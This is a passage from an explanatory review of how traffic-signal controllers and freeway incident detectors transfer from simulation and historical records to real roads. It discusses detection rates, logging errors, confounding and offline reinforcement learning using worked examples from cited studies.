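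Direct transfer always did worse than a policy trained in SUMO on the true objective. Only reward inference reduced this gap. It runs several short trial policies, each trained on a single component such as queue length, and records the total score that each receives in SUMO. A regression then estimates the component weights that best explain those scores, and the controller retrains with these weights in CityFlow. The method also keeps the original policy as a candidate, so it cannot end up worse than direct transfer. The other two methods, which lacked this precaution, did worse than direct transfer on balance.

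Al Rafi and colleagues had to correct their fairness measure. It originally penalised long queues and differences in how many vehicles got through the junction from each approach. In complete gridlock no vehicles get through from any direction, so those differences are close to zero, and a gridlocked junction scored better than one with reasonably fair control. The team noticed the problem because they could inspect the simulated traffic, and they added a penalty for waiting time to prevent it. A city that discovered the flaw through a live controller would have had its streets blocked first.

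### What single runs and simulated streets leave uncertain

Every result in Sim2Signal comes from a single training run for each combination of network, setting and method, all with the same random seed. The ranges reported around each average come from the five best evaluations of one run, so they do not show how much retraining the controller would change the result.

The tables suggest that it could change a lot. At the three Bullhead City junctions, the DQN controller had a gap of 1,951 seconds with a 50-metre detection zone, 260 with a 20-metre zone and 1,521 with a 10-metre zone. At the three Cologne junctions, it did worse with a 5 per cent failure rate than with 50 per cent. More severe faults should not help, so these results probably depend on which detectors failed and on chance variation in training. Medians over many networks are more reliable than any single figure, including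 the 42-minute trips in Bullhead City.

The choice of controller also matters more than the headline comparison implies. With the best mitigation method in each case, the gaps for the DQN controller and PressLight were within a factor of two of each other in 76 per cent of cases. Without mitigation, the gaps could be far apart, so a test of one controller on one network is weak evidence about another controller or network. Under the mildest noise, the gap at the single Bullhead City junction was 251 seconds for DQN and 7 seconds for PressLight, but at the three junctions in the same city it was 120 seconds for DQN and 2,080 seconds for PressLight.

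The team found the largest gaps on congested networks, which is plausible because a junction with spare capacity can recover from a few bad decisions. Most faults barely affected the single Ingolstadt junction, where the average travel time was 30 seconds. However, travel time is a rough measure of congestion, since trips through a large network take longer even on empty roads.

A more basic limitation of using SUMO as the street is that it contains only the differences the researchers thought of, and they tuned most of the methods to the kind of difference under test. The method for delays assumed a delay, and the one for faulty sensors assumed faulty sensors. On a real street, the agency would see only that queues were longer than the simulator predicted, and would first have to find out whether the detectors, the signal equipment, the drivers or all three were responsible. Al Rafi and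 colleagues recommend identifying and correcting the specific mismatch instead of training for general robustness, but their benchmark gives each method the correct diagnosis.

None of the 33 settings represents a crash, because lane closures and combinations of different gaps are left to future work. A crash would combine several gaps, since it closes a lane, changes how nearby drivers move and may leave a stationary queue on top of a detector, which then counts no vehicles.

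## Incident detectors trained on simulated accidents and tested on recorded ones

None of the tests between two simulators included a crash. The most direct evidence on crashes comes from freeways, where researchers have trained detection programs on simulated incidents and tested them on recordings from real roads. An incident here is anything that suddenly reduces a road's capacity, such as a crash, a broken-down car or a spilled load. The recordings come from loops, coils of wire in the road surface that send readings every 20 or 30 seconds. Police and operators' logs show when and where the incidents happened.

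### Detection rate, false alarm rate and time to detection

The detection rate is the share of incidents in the test data that a program detects. The false alarm rate is usually the share of its decisions that are false alarms. With three decisions a minute, a rate of 0.1 per cent means about 4.3 false alarms a day on each road section (Dia and Rose, 1997, *A Variable Threshold Incident Detection Model*). The mean time to detection is the average delay between the start of an incident and the alarm. It covers only detected incidents, so a program that misses all the difficult ones can still have a short mean time.

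Most detectors give each reading a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Dia and Rose trained a neural network on real incidents in Melbourne and tried different thresholds on 40 other incidents. They counted an incident as detected only if the alarm came within five minutes.

| Alarm threshold | Incidents detected | False alarm rate | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
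| 0.30 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 0.755% | 156 s |
| 0.50 | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 0.273% | 181 s |
| 0.64 | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 0.065% | 203 s |
| 0.695 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.013% | 216 s |
| 0.71 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 0% | 200 s |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.64 removes more than 90 per cent of the false alarms, but the detector misses three more incidents and the mean detection time rises by 47 seconds. Raising it further to 0.695 causes the detector to miss another 13 incidents and removes few false alarms, because few are left. The mean detection time falls again at 0.71, probably because the 13 incidents still detected are the most obvious ones.

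Waiting for several alarms in a row, which researchers call a persistence test, has a similar effect.

Ritchie and Abdulhai (1997), in *Development Testing and Evaluation of Advanced Techniques for Freeway Incident Detection*, asked 15 American traffic management centres what performance they would accept. The seven that replied wanted, on average, a detection rate of at least 88.3 per cent and a false alarm rate of at most 1.8 per cent. With a decision every 30 seconds, 1.8 per cent is about 52 false alarms a day on every section of road. Operators seem unlikely to tolerate so many, and some may have understood the figure as the share of alarms that are false.

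### From simulated to recorded incidents on SR-91

Ritchie and Cheu (1993), in *Simulation of freeway incident detection using artificial neural networks*, trained a neural network in a simulator calibrated for one mile of urban freeway. They tested it only on further simulated data and concluded that neural networks could improve considerably on established algorithms. Cheu and Ritchie (1995), in *Automated detection of lane-blocking freeway incidents using artificial neural networks*, compared three types of network and found that a feed-forward network, which passes the readings through successive layers of weighted sums, performed best.

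Ritchie and Abdulhai later tested this network alongside a probabilistic network of their own. The training data for both came from 1,780 simulated incidents on a five-mile section of SR-91, a freeway in Orange County, California. Each simulation supplied 27 minutes of loop readings, including a 10-minute incident. They tested both networks on simulated incidents held back from training, on nine recorded incidents from SR-91, and on about 45 recorded lane-blocking incidents from I-880, a freeway in the Oakland area. The table gives detection rate, false alarm rate and mean time to detection, without a persistence test.

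| Test data | Feed-forward network | Probabilistic network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated incidents, SR-91 | 79.7%, 1.46%, 194 s | 100%, 4.77%, 70 s |
| Recorded incidents, SR-91 | 89%, 0.02%, 30 s | 100%, 0.39%, 22 s |
| Recorded incidents, I-880 | 35%, 0%, 306 s | 31%, 0.40%, 1,080 s |

On SR-91, both networks did at least as well on recorded incidents as on simulated ones, and raised far fewer false alarms on the recordings. This doesn't show that real traffic is easier, because Ritchie and Abdulhai counted false alarms in the recordings only in data away from the incidents, while the simulated runs consist entirely of the minutes around an incident, when queues are forming or clearing. The recordings also cover only incidents that the police or operators had noticed, nine in all.

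Nine incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. The feed-forward network detected eight of them, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 52 to almost 100 per cent. The network is therefore unlikely to fail completely on real traffic, but its detection rate may still be considerably lower there than in simulation.

### The failure on I-880

On I-880, both networks missed about two thirds of the incidents, and the probabilistic network took 18 minutes on average to detect the rest. Ritchie and Abdulhai considered neither result acceptable.

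The SR-91 test involves only the change from simulated to recorded data, while the I-880 test also involves a change of road. The feed-forward network detected 8 of 9 incidents on SR-91 and about 16 of 45 on I-880. If it were equally good on both roads, the probability of a difference this large would be less than 1%. So the change of road, or something that came with it, probably reduced detection more than the change from simulated to recorded data did.

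Ritchie and Abdulhai attribute the networks' failure to the mildness of the I-880 incidents. Average occupancy upstream of them never exceeded 40 to 50 per cent, while in the SR-91 training data it reached 80 to 100 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out the simulation as a cause. A wider range of simulated queues, including milder ones, might have prepared the networks for I-880. If so, the training scenarios were too narrow, which the developers could have corrected before testing the networks on recorded incidents.

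The loops may also have contributed. *Development and Testing of Operational Incident Detection Algorithms* (1997), by Payne and Thompson for the US Federal Highway Administration, found that neighbouring loop stations on I-880 consistently gave different speeds in free-flowing traffic. Payne and Thompson attributed the differences to biased measurements because they were so widespread. A network with fixed thresholds would treat such a bias as a difference in traffic.

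Other algorithms besides these two networks also transferred poorly. Abdulhai (1996), in *A Neuro-Genetic-Based Universally Transferable Freeway Incident Detection Framework*, tested the best-known existing algorithms on records from I-880 and from I-35W in Minneapolis and found a serious lack of transferability in all of them. But some conventional algorithms had also been calibrated on the SR-91 simulations, so this finding does not separate the effect of changing roads from the effect of moving from simulated to real data. None of these studies reports the cleaner test of training a network on I-880 records and running it unchanged on I-35W. Payne and Thompson had prepared a test of their Minnesota algorithms in San Diego, but their project ended before they ran it.

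### How the probabilistic network adjusts to a new road

The probabilistic network stores every training example, labelled as "incident" or "no incident". For each new reading, the network computes the distance d to every stored example. Each example contributes exp(−d²/2σ²), where the smoothing parameter σ sets how quickly the contribution decreases with distance. The average contribution of the incident examples, f₁, estimates how typical the reading is of incidents, and the average contribution of the no-incident examples, f₂, estimates how typical it is of ordinary traffic.

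Ritchie and Abdulhai's version first rescales the readings so that measurements that rise and fall together are not counted twice. With a persistence test of one extra interval, this raised the detection rate on simulated incidents from 75 to 95.6 per cent, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.26 to 2.59 per cent.

The network raises an alarm if

f₁ / f₂ ≥ (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed incident) × (probability of no incident ÷ probability of an incident)

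Suppose two stored incidents are at distances of 1σ and 2σ from a new reading, and two examples of ordinary traffic are at 2σ and 3σ. Then f₁ is about 0.37, f₂ is about 0.07, and their ratio is about 5. If one reading in 1,000 comes from an incident and a missed incident is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio has to reach 999 ÷ 100, or about 10, so the detector raises no alarm. On a road where one reading in 400 comes from an incident, the ratio only has to reach about 4, and the same reading triggers an alarm.

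An agency can therefore adjust the network to a new road's accident frequency by changing one number, much as with the odds correction. Ritchie and Abdulhai did not test this. They set both ratios on the right-hand side to 1 because the other programs had no such settings. The adjustment would not have solved the problem on I-880, since it changes how readily the network raises an alarm but not its stored examples of incidents.

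Those examples are easy to replace, however. Storing 35,000 of them took the probabilistic network less than a minute on a workstation of the time, while training the feed-forward network took about 13 hours. Ritchie and Abdulhai overwrote older examples with the I-880 incidents that the probabilistic network had detected, about 14 of the 45, and with the ordinary traffic it had classified correctly. They then tested it on all the I-880 data again. With a persistence test of one interval, the detection rate rose from 29 to 98 per cent, the false alarm rate fell from 0.02 per cent to zero, and the mean time to detection fell from 1,188 to 79 seconds.

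The second test included the incidents used for the update, which weakens its results. But these were only about a third of the total, so the network must also have detected about 30 others that it had missed before. This is good evidence that a few local examples can make up for much of what the simulation lacked. The zero false alarm rate is much weaker evidence, because nearly all the ordinary traffic in the second test was also used for the update. In practice, an operator would also have to confirm each alarm before the network stored it, or the network would store false alarms as examples of incidents.

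Abdulhai, Ritchie and Iyer (1999), in *Implementation of Advanced Techniques for Automated Freeway Incident Detection*, give the same comparison for I-35W. Without a persistence test, the network detected 76 per cent of incidents before the update, with a false alarm rate of 8.16 per cent and a mean time to detection of 415 seconds. That false alarm rate would mean about 235 false alarms a day on each section. After the update, the three figures were 98.5 per cent, 0.011 per cent and 48 seconds. If the team again used the detected incidents for the update, the network had already seen three quarters of the test incidents, so the improvement on I-35W is weaker evidence than the one on I-880. By 1999 they had also started running the network on live data from five miles of the 405 freeway in southern California, but had not yet evaluated it.

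Researchers in Singapore took up the idea. *Development and adaptation of constructive probabilistic neural network in freeway incident detection* (2002) describes a related network trained on simulated incidents in Singapore and then adapted to I-880. Srinivasan, Jin and Cheu (2004), in *Evaluation of adaptive neural network models for freeway incident detection*, compared how well three such networks adapted. The rule learner nFOIL was also assessed on simulated data from a Singapore expressway and recorded data from I-880, with favourable results. The study's summary does not mention applying any rule learned from the simulation to I-880, so these results are not evidence of transfer.

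### Detectors trained on recorded incidents

If programs trained on real incidents share a problem with the simulator-trained networks, simulation alone cannot be the cause. Dia and Rose developed their network on 60 real incidents from Melbourne and tested it on the 40 in the earlier table. They chose a threshold of 0.64 with a persistence test, which gave a detection rate of 82.5 per cent, a false alarm rate of 0.065 per cent and a mean time to detection of 203 seconds. The detection rate was only 66.7 per cent for incidents that blocked a single lane.

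They then filmed one section of the Tullamarine Freeway day and night for 33 days and ran the network on its loop data. The network detected all five incidents, after 108 seconds on average, but it also raised 1,756 false alarms, or about 53 a day across both directions. Of these, 1,198 came from ordinary congestion and 553 from periods without traffic, when all the readings were zero. The false alarm rate was 0.62 per cent, almost ten times the rate in the earlier test. Recordings of the minutes around an incident, even a real one, were evidently a poor sample of ordinary days and nights.

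Dia and Rose reduced the false alarms to 206, about six a day, by raising the threshold to 0.695 between midnight and 4 p.m. The network still detected all five incidents. However, they chose those hours after examining the alarms from the same 33 days, so the results might be worse in another month. At the higher threshold, the network had detected only half of the 40 test incidents.

The video also showed drivers slowing down to look at an incident on the opposite carriageway, which caused many further alarms. Dia and Rose did not count these alarms as false, although they could lead an operator to send help to the wrong carriageway.

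Payne and Thompson trained decision trees on the I-880 records. The trees detected most of the incidents in the training data but raised so many false alarms in congestion that Payne and Thompson did not calculate formal measures. Many branches made no physical sense, and some rested on only a few examples, which suggests that the trees had fitted peculiarities of the training data. Training on real data did not prevent this, and may have made it worse because the records contained only a few dozen incidents.

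In Minnesota's Twin Cities, Payne and Thompson made the task easier by classifying each new queue once instead of classifying every reading. During one three-hour morning period, the loops registered the front of a queue 3,959 times, but these readings came from only 39 separate congestion events. When they added this queue tracking to the California algorithm, an older hand-built program, its false alarms over a week fell from 1,152 to 33. The approach does not detect incidents inside an existing queue, which is a serious weakness on a road with heavy rush-hour traffic.

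They also define the measures by event, so their false alarm rate is the share of ordinary queues that trigger an alarm. A rate of 5 per cent by this definition is far better than false alarms in 5 per cent of all 30-second decisions, so rates from different studies can't be meaningfully compared without accounting for the difference.

During some real incidents in the Twin Cities data, 1,600 to 1,800 vehicles per hour got through in each lane. If a lane can carry 2,000, that is a saturation of 80 to 90 per cent, about twice the threshold below which the short tree from the Barcelona simulations reported an accident.

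### Errors in incident logs

All these detection rates depend on records of when and where the incidents happened. The I-880 log has about 1,500 entries from 1993, which student drivers collected during a study of freeway patrols. The drivers gave locations only to the nearest quarter mile, and Payne and Thompson found several that were clearly wrong. Many entries concerned events with little or no effect on traffic.

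Payne and Thompson therefore searched the loop data near each reported time and place for a sudden change between neighbouring stations. They located 59 incidents, of which 39 were suitable for training. When they also tried to determine when each incident began and ended, only 32 remained. Dia and Rose also kept only incidents that were visible in the loop data.

This selection is reasonable for training, but it makes the tests easier. The detection rate covers only incidents that a person could already see in the same readings. On I-880, incidents visible in the readings were about 4 per cent of the logged events. Most of the others were probably breakdowns on the shoulder that need no automatic alarm, but the tests cannot show how many were serious.

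Late log entries distort the measured detection delay. In Melbourne, operators detected incidents an average of 6.9 minutes after they occurred, and when busy they sometimes left the time out of the log. If Dia and Rose had used the operators' times as the start of each incident, their network would have appeared to detect incidents about three and a half minutes before they happened, and alarms in those minutes would have counted as false.

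They estimated the start from the loop data instead, and concluded that the network could halve the operators' delay, from 6.9 to 3.4 minutes. This comparison favours the network, because the 3.4-minute average leaves out the seven incidents it missed or detected after more than five minutes. If operators had detected those seven after their usual 6.9 minutes, the average for all 40 would have been 4 minutes, still a clear improvement.

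Estimating an incident's start from loop data can leave out the time before the queue reaches a loop. After the update on I-880, the probabilistic network had a mean time to detection of 15 seconds without a persistence test. Loop stations there are 1,000 to 3,300 feet apart, and a queue that grows at 10 miles an hour needs more than a minute to cover 1,000 feet. The recorded start was therefore probably when the readings changed, and the real delay after a crash would be longer.

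Logs also omit incidents that nobody reported, so a test counts a correct detection of one as a false alarm. Payne and Thompson's trees raised alarms for several reported incidents that had been too uncertain to include in the training data, so at least some apparent false alarms were correct. Cameras largely solve this problem. In the Twin Cities, an operator looked at each new queue on closed-circuit television, labelled 64 as caused by incidents and 239 as ordinary, and left out any that remained unclear.

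### Studies since 2024

Some researchers still train and test incident detectors entirely in simulation. *Developing a Machine-Learning-Based Automatic Incident Detection System for Traffic Safety* (2024) used the simulator VISSIM to model a freeway in the United Arab Emirates. In cross-validation, its neural network detected 94 of 99 simulated incidents, with a false alarm rate of 1.01 per cent and a mean time to detection of 0.89 minutes. The five it missed all blocked one lane in light traffic. In a separate simulated test, it detected every incident, with a false alarm rate of 1.29 per cent and a mean time to detection of 1.6 minutes. After the researchers merged false alarms that followed one another within two minutes, 45 remained in 29 hours. The researchers call validation with real data essential.

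The user of a simulator still decides how it represents a crash. *IncidentNet* (2024) describes a detector for city streets that was trained on incidents simulated in SUMO as stopped vehicles. Its developers also slowed all traffic within a radius that depended on the severity of the incident. This may be more realistic than leaving other drivers unaffected, but the detector then learns from a slowdown whose extent the developers chose.

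Other studies use only recorded data. *FPMT* (2024) tested a detector on four real data sets, including the I-880 records, which were then about thirty years old. *Know Unreported Roadway Incidents in Real-time* (2024) cites a newer benchmark, FT-AED, for the early detection of unusual events on freeways.

*Decentralised Traffic Incident Detection via Network Lasso* (2024) used readings from 24 sections of Interstate 80 near Sacramento and made real incidents 5 per cent of each test set. This share is convenient for measuring detection, but it makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. For example, if a program detects 80 per cent of incident readings and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others, 81 per cent of its alarms in such a test set are correct. If one reading in 1,000 comes from an incident, only 7 per cent of its alarms are correct.

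The most informative recent test on recorded crashes is *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025), which used data from a small share of vehicles instead of data from loop detectors. The researchers set the alarm threshold on summer data and applied it unchanged to winter data. Over both seasons, the system detected 62 of 83 crashes (75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 83) and raised three false alarms in 491 cases without a crash. About 95 per cent of its alarms were correct, but this share would be lower in continuous use, where crashes are much rarer than the one in every seven cases in the test.

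The missed crashes were mostly minor events that did not disturb traffic in the lanes. In one of them, a vehicle pulled onto the right shoulder and caught fire. The researchers regard such events as outside the scope of their system. That is defensible for a system that manages queues, but an operator would still want to know about the fire in order to send a fire engine.

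## Rules learned from historical records

A detector trained on recorded incidents learns from real drivers instead of simulated ones. But the Melbourne network still raised about 53 false alarms a day in continuous use, and incident logs also contain wrong times and places. Records are harder to use for learning a rule that chooses actions, such as speed limits or green lights, because they contain only what operators or older controllers did, and operators do not choose at random when to act.

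### Missing actions and confounding

Historical records contain outcomes only for actions that someone took, so a program has to extrapolate from those to estimate the effects of other actions. For example, if a signal has always given the side road at least 15 seconds of green, the program can estimate the effect of 10 seconds from the effects of 15 and 20 seconds, but that estimate relies on an assumption about traffic, much as a simulator does.

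The outcomes of recorded actions can also mislead, because operators act when they expect trouble. Suppose a motorway's records cover 1,000 half-hour periods, and operators lowered the speed limit in 200 of them, mostly in heavy traffic.

| Traffic | Periods with a lower limit | Of these, with a queue | Periods with the usual limit | Of these, with a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 180 | 90 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
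| Light | 20 | 1 (5%) | 780 | 78 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 91 (45.5%) | 800 | 90 (11.3%) |

Queues are less common with the lower limit in both heavy and light traffic. But in the totals in the bottom row, they are four times as common with the lower limit, because heavy traffic leads both to queues and to the decision to lower the limit. Statisticians call this confounding. A program that compared only the totals would learn not to lower the limit.

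The usual correction is to compare periods with similar traffic and weight the results by how common each level of traffic is. Heavy traffic makes up 20 per cent of the periods here. If operators always lowered the limit, queues would form in 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 per cent of periods. If they never lowered it, queues would form in 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent.

This correction works only if the records contain whatever the operators reacted to. An operator may have lowered the limit after seeing a smoking lorry on a camera or taking a call from the police. If the records contain only detector readings, that period looks like ordinary heavy traffic, and the lower limit appears to have caused the queue that followed. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the error. The error is probably worst for crashes, because operators often know things about a crash that no detector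 measures.

When operators follow a practice consistently, the records also contain few exceptions for judging whether it works. The usual limit stayed in force in only 20 periods of heavy traffic. A queue formed in 12 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with a queue runs from roughly 39 to 78 per cent. That range includes the 50 per cent for the lower limit, so the data are not enough to conclude that lowering the limit helps in heavy traffic.

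### Inverse propensity weighting

Before installing a new rule, an agency would like to know how well it would have done in the recorded situations. Estimating this from another controller's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. A standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which uses the same weights as Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu. The propensity is the probability that the recorded controller would take a given action in a given situation, and the estimate is

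(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)] rᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded decisions, and rᵢ is the outcome of decision i, for example 1 for a queue and 0 for no queue. π is the probability that the new rule would choose the recorded action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, and μ is the propensity.

Weighting the motorway records gives an estimate for a rule that always lowers the limit. Operators lowered it in 180 of 200 periods of heavy traffic, a propensity of 0.9, so each of those 180 periods counts 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times. In light traffic the propensity was 20 ÷ 800 = 0.025, so each period with a lower limit counts 40 times. Periods with the usual limit do not count, because the new rule would never have chosen it. The estimate is (90 × 1.11 + 1 × 40) ÷ 1,000, or 14 per cent, as before. Weighting also works when there are too many different situations to list in a table.

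The weight of 40 makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the data. If queues had formed in two of the 20 periods instead of one, the estimate would have been 18 per cent. If they had formed in three, it would have been 22 per cent, and lowering the limit would have looked harmful.

The method fails when the recorded controller never tried an action in some conditions. If operators had lowered the limit in all 200 periods of heavy traffic, the agency could evaluate a rule that never lowers it only from the periods of light traffic, with 78 queues counted 1.03 times each. The estimate for that rule would be 8 per cent, although the true figure is 20 per cent. The estimate for always lowering the limit would still be 14 per cent, so the agency would choose the worse rule, however many such records it had.

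A check like Tangri and Calliess's would detect this particular failure, because the weights would average 0.8 instead of 1. The agency would know that the estimate was invalid but would still not have the missing outcomes.

An agency could collect such outcomes by letting its signal controller occasionally deviate at random from its usual choice, within its safety limits. If the controller took its second choice in 5 per cent of decisions, those decisions would have weights of up to 20. For human operators, the propensities (the probabilities of choosing each action) are unknown, and estimating them from the log is again subject to the problem of unrecorded reasons.

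### How offline reinforcement learning overrates unseen actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of decisions, with no further trials. Each entry contains the observed traffic, the action, the reward and the traffic observed next. A deep Q-network trained on such a log adjusts its estimate for each recorded action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there.

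A controller that learns by trial soon takes an action it overrates, a queue grows, and the controller lowers its estimate. An offline learner never takes the action, so the error remains. Suppose four phases are available in the next state and each would really lead to a total reward of −50. The log contains two of them, and the network estimates those correctly. For the other two, it extrapolates −20 and −80. These errors cancel out on average, but the target uses the highest estimate, −20. With a reward of −9 and γ = 0.99, the target becomes −28.8 instead of −58.5. The error then enters the estimates for earlier states, and the optimiser's curse can add to it at every step because each update takes a maximum again.

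*A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reviews the usual ways to handle actions that are missing from the historical data. Some methods keep the policy close to the recorded decisions, and others deliberately lower the estimates for unrecorded actions. In-sample learning does not evaluate unrecorded actions at all.

A constraint can be a penalty. The policy then maximises the discounted total of r − α·f(π/μ), where f grows as the policy departs from the log and α sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues use f(x) = x − 1. Suppose the recorded controller gave green to the main road in 90 per cent of similar situations and to the side road in 10 per cent. The penalty per decision would be α × (1/0.9 − 1), or about 0.11α, for a policy that always chose the main road, and 9α for one that always chose the side road. For an action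 absent from the log, it would be infinite.

A large α makes the policy merely imitate the log, while a small one means it can again choose overrated actions. Li and colleagues set α to 0.01 because they found that stronger penalties could be too conservative and reduce performance.

They used an in-sample version of this objective. The policy learns to imitate recorded decisions, each weighted by 1 + (Q − V)/2α, or by zero if that is negative. Q is the estimated value of the decision and V is the estimated value of the state. With α = 0.01, a decision whose Q is 0.02 above V has a weight of 2, and one whose Q is at least 0.02 below V has a weight of zero. The policy can therefore combine good decisions from different days, but the records provide no evidence about signal timings that nobody has used.

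### Seven recorded days at a junction in Zhuzhou

Signal records often lack a measure of performance as well. At the junction in Zhuzhou, China, that Li and colleagues studied, cameras count the vehicles within about 150 metres of the stop line and the number that pass it, but they don't record queue lengths or delays, so a learning program has no reward to maximise.

D2TSC infers the delay with a model of how a queue grows and shrinks. Vehicles arrive at a constant rate. None leave during red, and during green they leave at a higher rate than they arrive until the queue is gone. In a simplified example, 0.2 vehicles arrive per second and the red lasts 60 seconds, so 12 vehicles are waiting when the light turns green. If 0.5 vehicles per second then leave, the queue shrinks by 0.3 per second and disappears after 40 seconds. The total delay is ½ × 12 × 100 = 600 vehicle-seconds, or an average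 of 30 seconds for each of the 20 vehicles that arrived in those 100 seconds.

A long queue extends beyond the cameras' range, which holds about 20 stationary cars. After the light turns green, the count of cars in view falls for about 25 seconds, until the cars at the far edge of the range start to move and others can follow them in. The count then stays level while queued cars from outside replace those that leave, so the length of this period indicates how many cars were out of sight. D2TSC finds the arrival rate, departure rate and initial count that best fit the camera data and calculates the delay from them. In a SUMO model of the junction, Li and colleagues found that the inferred delays closely matched the true ones.

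D2TSC learned from a log generated in SUMO, although the D2TSC paper calls the method "simulator-free". The team had seven days of real records from June 2023. They needed more data, because even a month of five-minute records contains only about 8,600 examples. They therefore trained a policy to imitate the recorded signal timings, ran it in a SUMO model and collected 100 simulated days. D2TSC learned from this log without further access to SUMO, and the team then tested it in the same model. The table gives the average total delay over the seven days, where lower is better.

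| Controller | Total delay in SUMO |
|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 6,256 |
| Adaptive controller already in commercial use at the junction | 4,612 |
| Imitation of the log | 4,659 |
| DemoLight, trained further on the log without a constraint | 8,408 |
| D2TSC | 4,526 |

DemoLight started by imitating the log and then trained on the same data with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Its delay was 80 per cent higher than under plain imitation and 34 per cent higher than under the timetable. Li and colleagues attribute the longer delay to distribution shift and accumulated overestimation.

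D2TSC reduced delay by 28 per cent compared with the timetable, but by only 1.9 per cent compared with the adaptive controller. Plain imitation reduced delay by 26 per cent, so most of the benefit came from decisions that were already in the log. The team consider the small gain over the adaptive controller significant because experts had tuned that controller carefully. But the same SUMO model produced both the training data and the test, so the 1.9 per cent advantage could easily disappear on a street where cars move off a little more slowly.

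### Learning to hold buses from trips without holding

Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tried to learn from a log that contained no actions. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch. A late bus has more passengers to pick up at each stop and gets later, while the bus behind it has fewer and catches up. Operators can prevent this by briefly holding a bus at a stop, but ordinary GPS records come from buses that were not held.

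The method treats random delays as if they were holds. If a bus takes longer than average between two stops, it arrives late at the next one, just as it would after a hold. The size of the supposed hold is

W/(ησ) × (travel time − average travel time)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of W, the longest hold the agency allows. Here σ is the standard deviation of the travel time, and η is a setting that the researchers choose. For example, with W = 60 seconds, σ = 30 seconds and η = 2, a trip that takes 15 seconds longer than average counts as a 15-second hold. With η = 1 it would count as a 30-second hold, which overstates what the bus experienced.

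Shen and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the effects of supposed and real holds, assuming that small changes in arrival time have limited effects. The bound is smallest when η is close to W/σ, but it always includes a term proportional to σ. On routes where travel times vary a lot, the log therefore contains a wider range of supposed holds, but they resemble real ones less closely.

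The idea partly solves the problem of missing actions. If delays are truly random, it also avoids confounding, because nobody chose when they happened. But many delays on real streets are not random. A traffic jam that slows one bus is likely to slow the next one too, so the gap between them hardly changes, whereas a hold delays only one bus. Delays in the GPS records would then misrepresent the effect of holding. The test could not reveal this if, as the description suggests, the simulator draws each bus's travel time independently from a distribution fitted to the records.

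The test used a simulator of route 34, a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China. The team fitted the simulator partly to real GPS data but trained the policy on 50 simulated morning peaks. They also used simulated results to choose η and other settings for the main comparison.

In the simulator, the offline policy did about as well as one that learned by trial, which caused around 40 mornings of irregular service and excessive holding before it became useful. The offline policy needed about 25 per cent less holding time than a hand-written holding rule to keep the standard deviation of the intervals between buses at 120 seconds.

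A policy trained on 50 peaks in which the hand-written rule controlled the buses did worse than the rule. Shen and colleagues suggest that the rule produced too narrow a range of actions, while random delays produced long and short holds in all kinds of situations. Their method also has no explicit penalty for unrecorded actions, so overrating those actions may have contributed. Many agencies have logs like this, recorded under a controller that follows a fixed rule.

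To avoid testing bad policies on passengers, the team also tried to choose between policies without a simulator. They ranked the policies by the value that each policy's own network predicted for it. The predictions were too low, rather than too high as is usual, but their rank correlation with the simulated results was 0.67. The five highest-ranked policies had standard deviations of 98 to 125 seconds, compared with 96 for the best policy available. The ranking can help discard policies that have learned nothing, but an agency would still need to try the remaining ones on the road, as Shen and colleagues recommend.

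### What happens when traffic changes after training

Historical records describe past traffic, and a policy learned from them stays the same unless someone retrains it. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) show how quickly this can matter in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They fed vehicle records from a Chinese city into SUMO, trained a signal controller on one day and tested it on the next. Traffic volumes on the two days were very similar until around 19:00, when they rose suddenly on the second day only. The controller performed well until then but ended up with a traffic jam. A second version, which continued learning during the test, kept travel times fairly low.

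Zheng and colleagues call the failed controller offline because it did not update during the test. It had learned by trial and error in the SUMO simulator, so its failure is not evidence against learning from operators' logs in particular. A policy learned from either source can fail this way if its training data lack such a surge. The example covers one junction on one evening, but a jam after a single unfamiliar surge is a serious failure for a controller that would run every day.

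In another experiment, closer to learning from a log, they trained a version of the controller on random decisions, for instance keeping the current phase 70 per cent of the time and changing it the other 30 per cent. Even with the best of several probabilities, this version did considerably worse than the original. A likely reason is that a randomly controlled junction rarely gets into the situations that a good controller produces, so the log contains little about them. Missing actions cannot be the reason, because random decisions cover every action.

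Continuous learning would mean experimenting on live traffic. Frequent retraining is a safer way to follow gradual changes, and it may not need much data. Shen and colleagues' bus policy mostly kept the standard deviation below 120 seconds when trained on more than five simulated mornings, and training took less than a minute. But retraining can't respond to a crash, which changes traffic within minutes, before there are any new records to learn from.

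### Records against simulation in Bergen, Sydney and Wiesbaden

Few studies compare records and simulation on the same real roads. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues did so for a simpler task, estimating the flow on road sections without live sensors from the flow on sections that have them. Their model divides the city into zones and estimates the missing flows in each zone as weighted sums of the measured ones. They trained it on older records from each city and tested it on data from September and October 2021. In Bergen, for example, the model used live data from 54 sections to estimate the flow on 34 others, whose measurements the team had set aside for the test.

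The alternative was an Aimsun simulation with 8 to 12 typical daily demand patterns per city, from which the team selected one for each day. In Bergen and Sydney, the model trained on records was much more accurate than the simulation. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, because people travelled differently in autumn 2021 than in the months used to build the demand patterns, and the simulation could not adapt.

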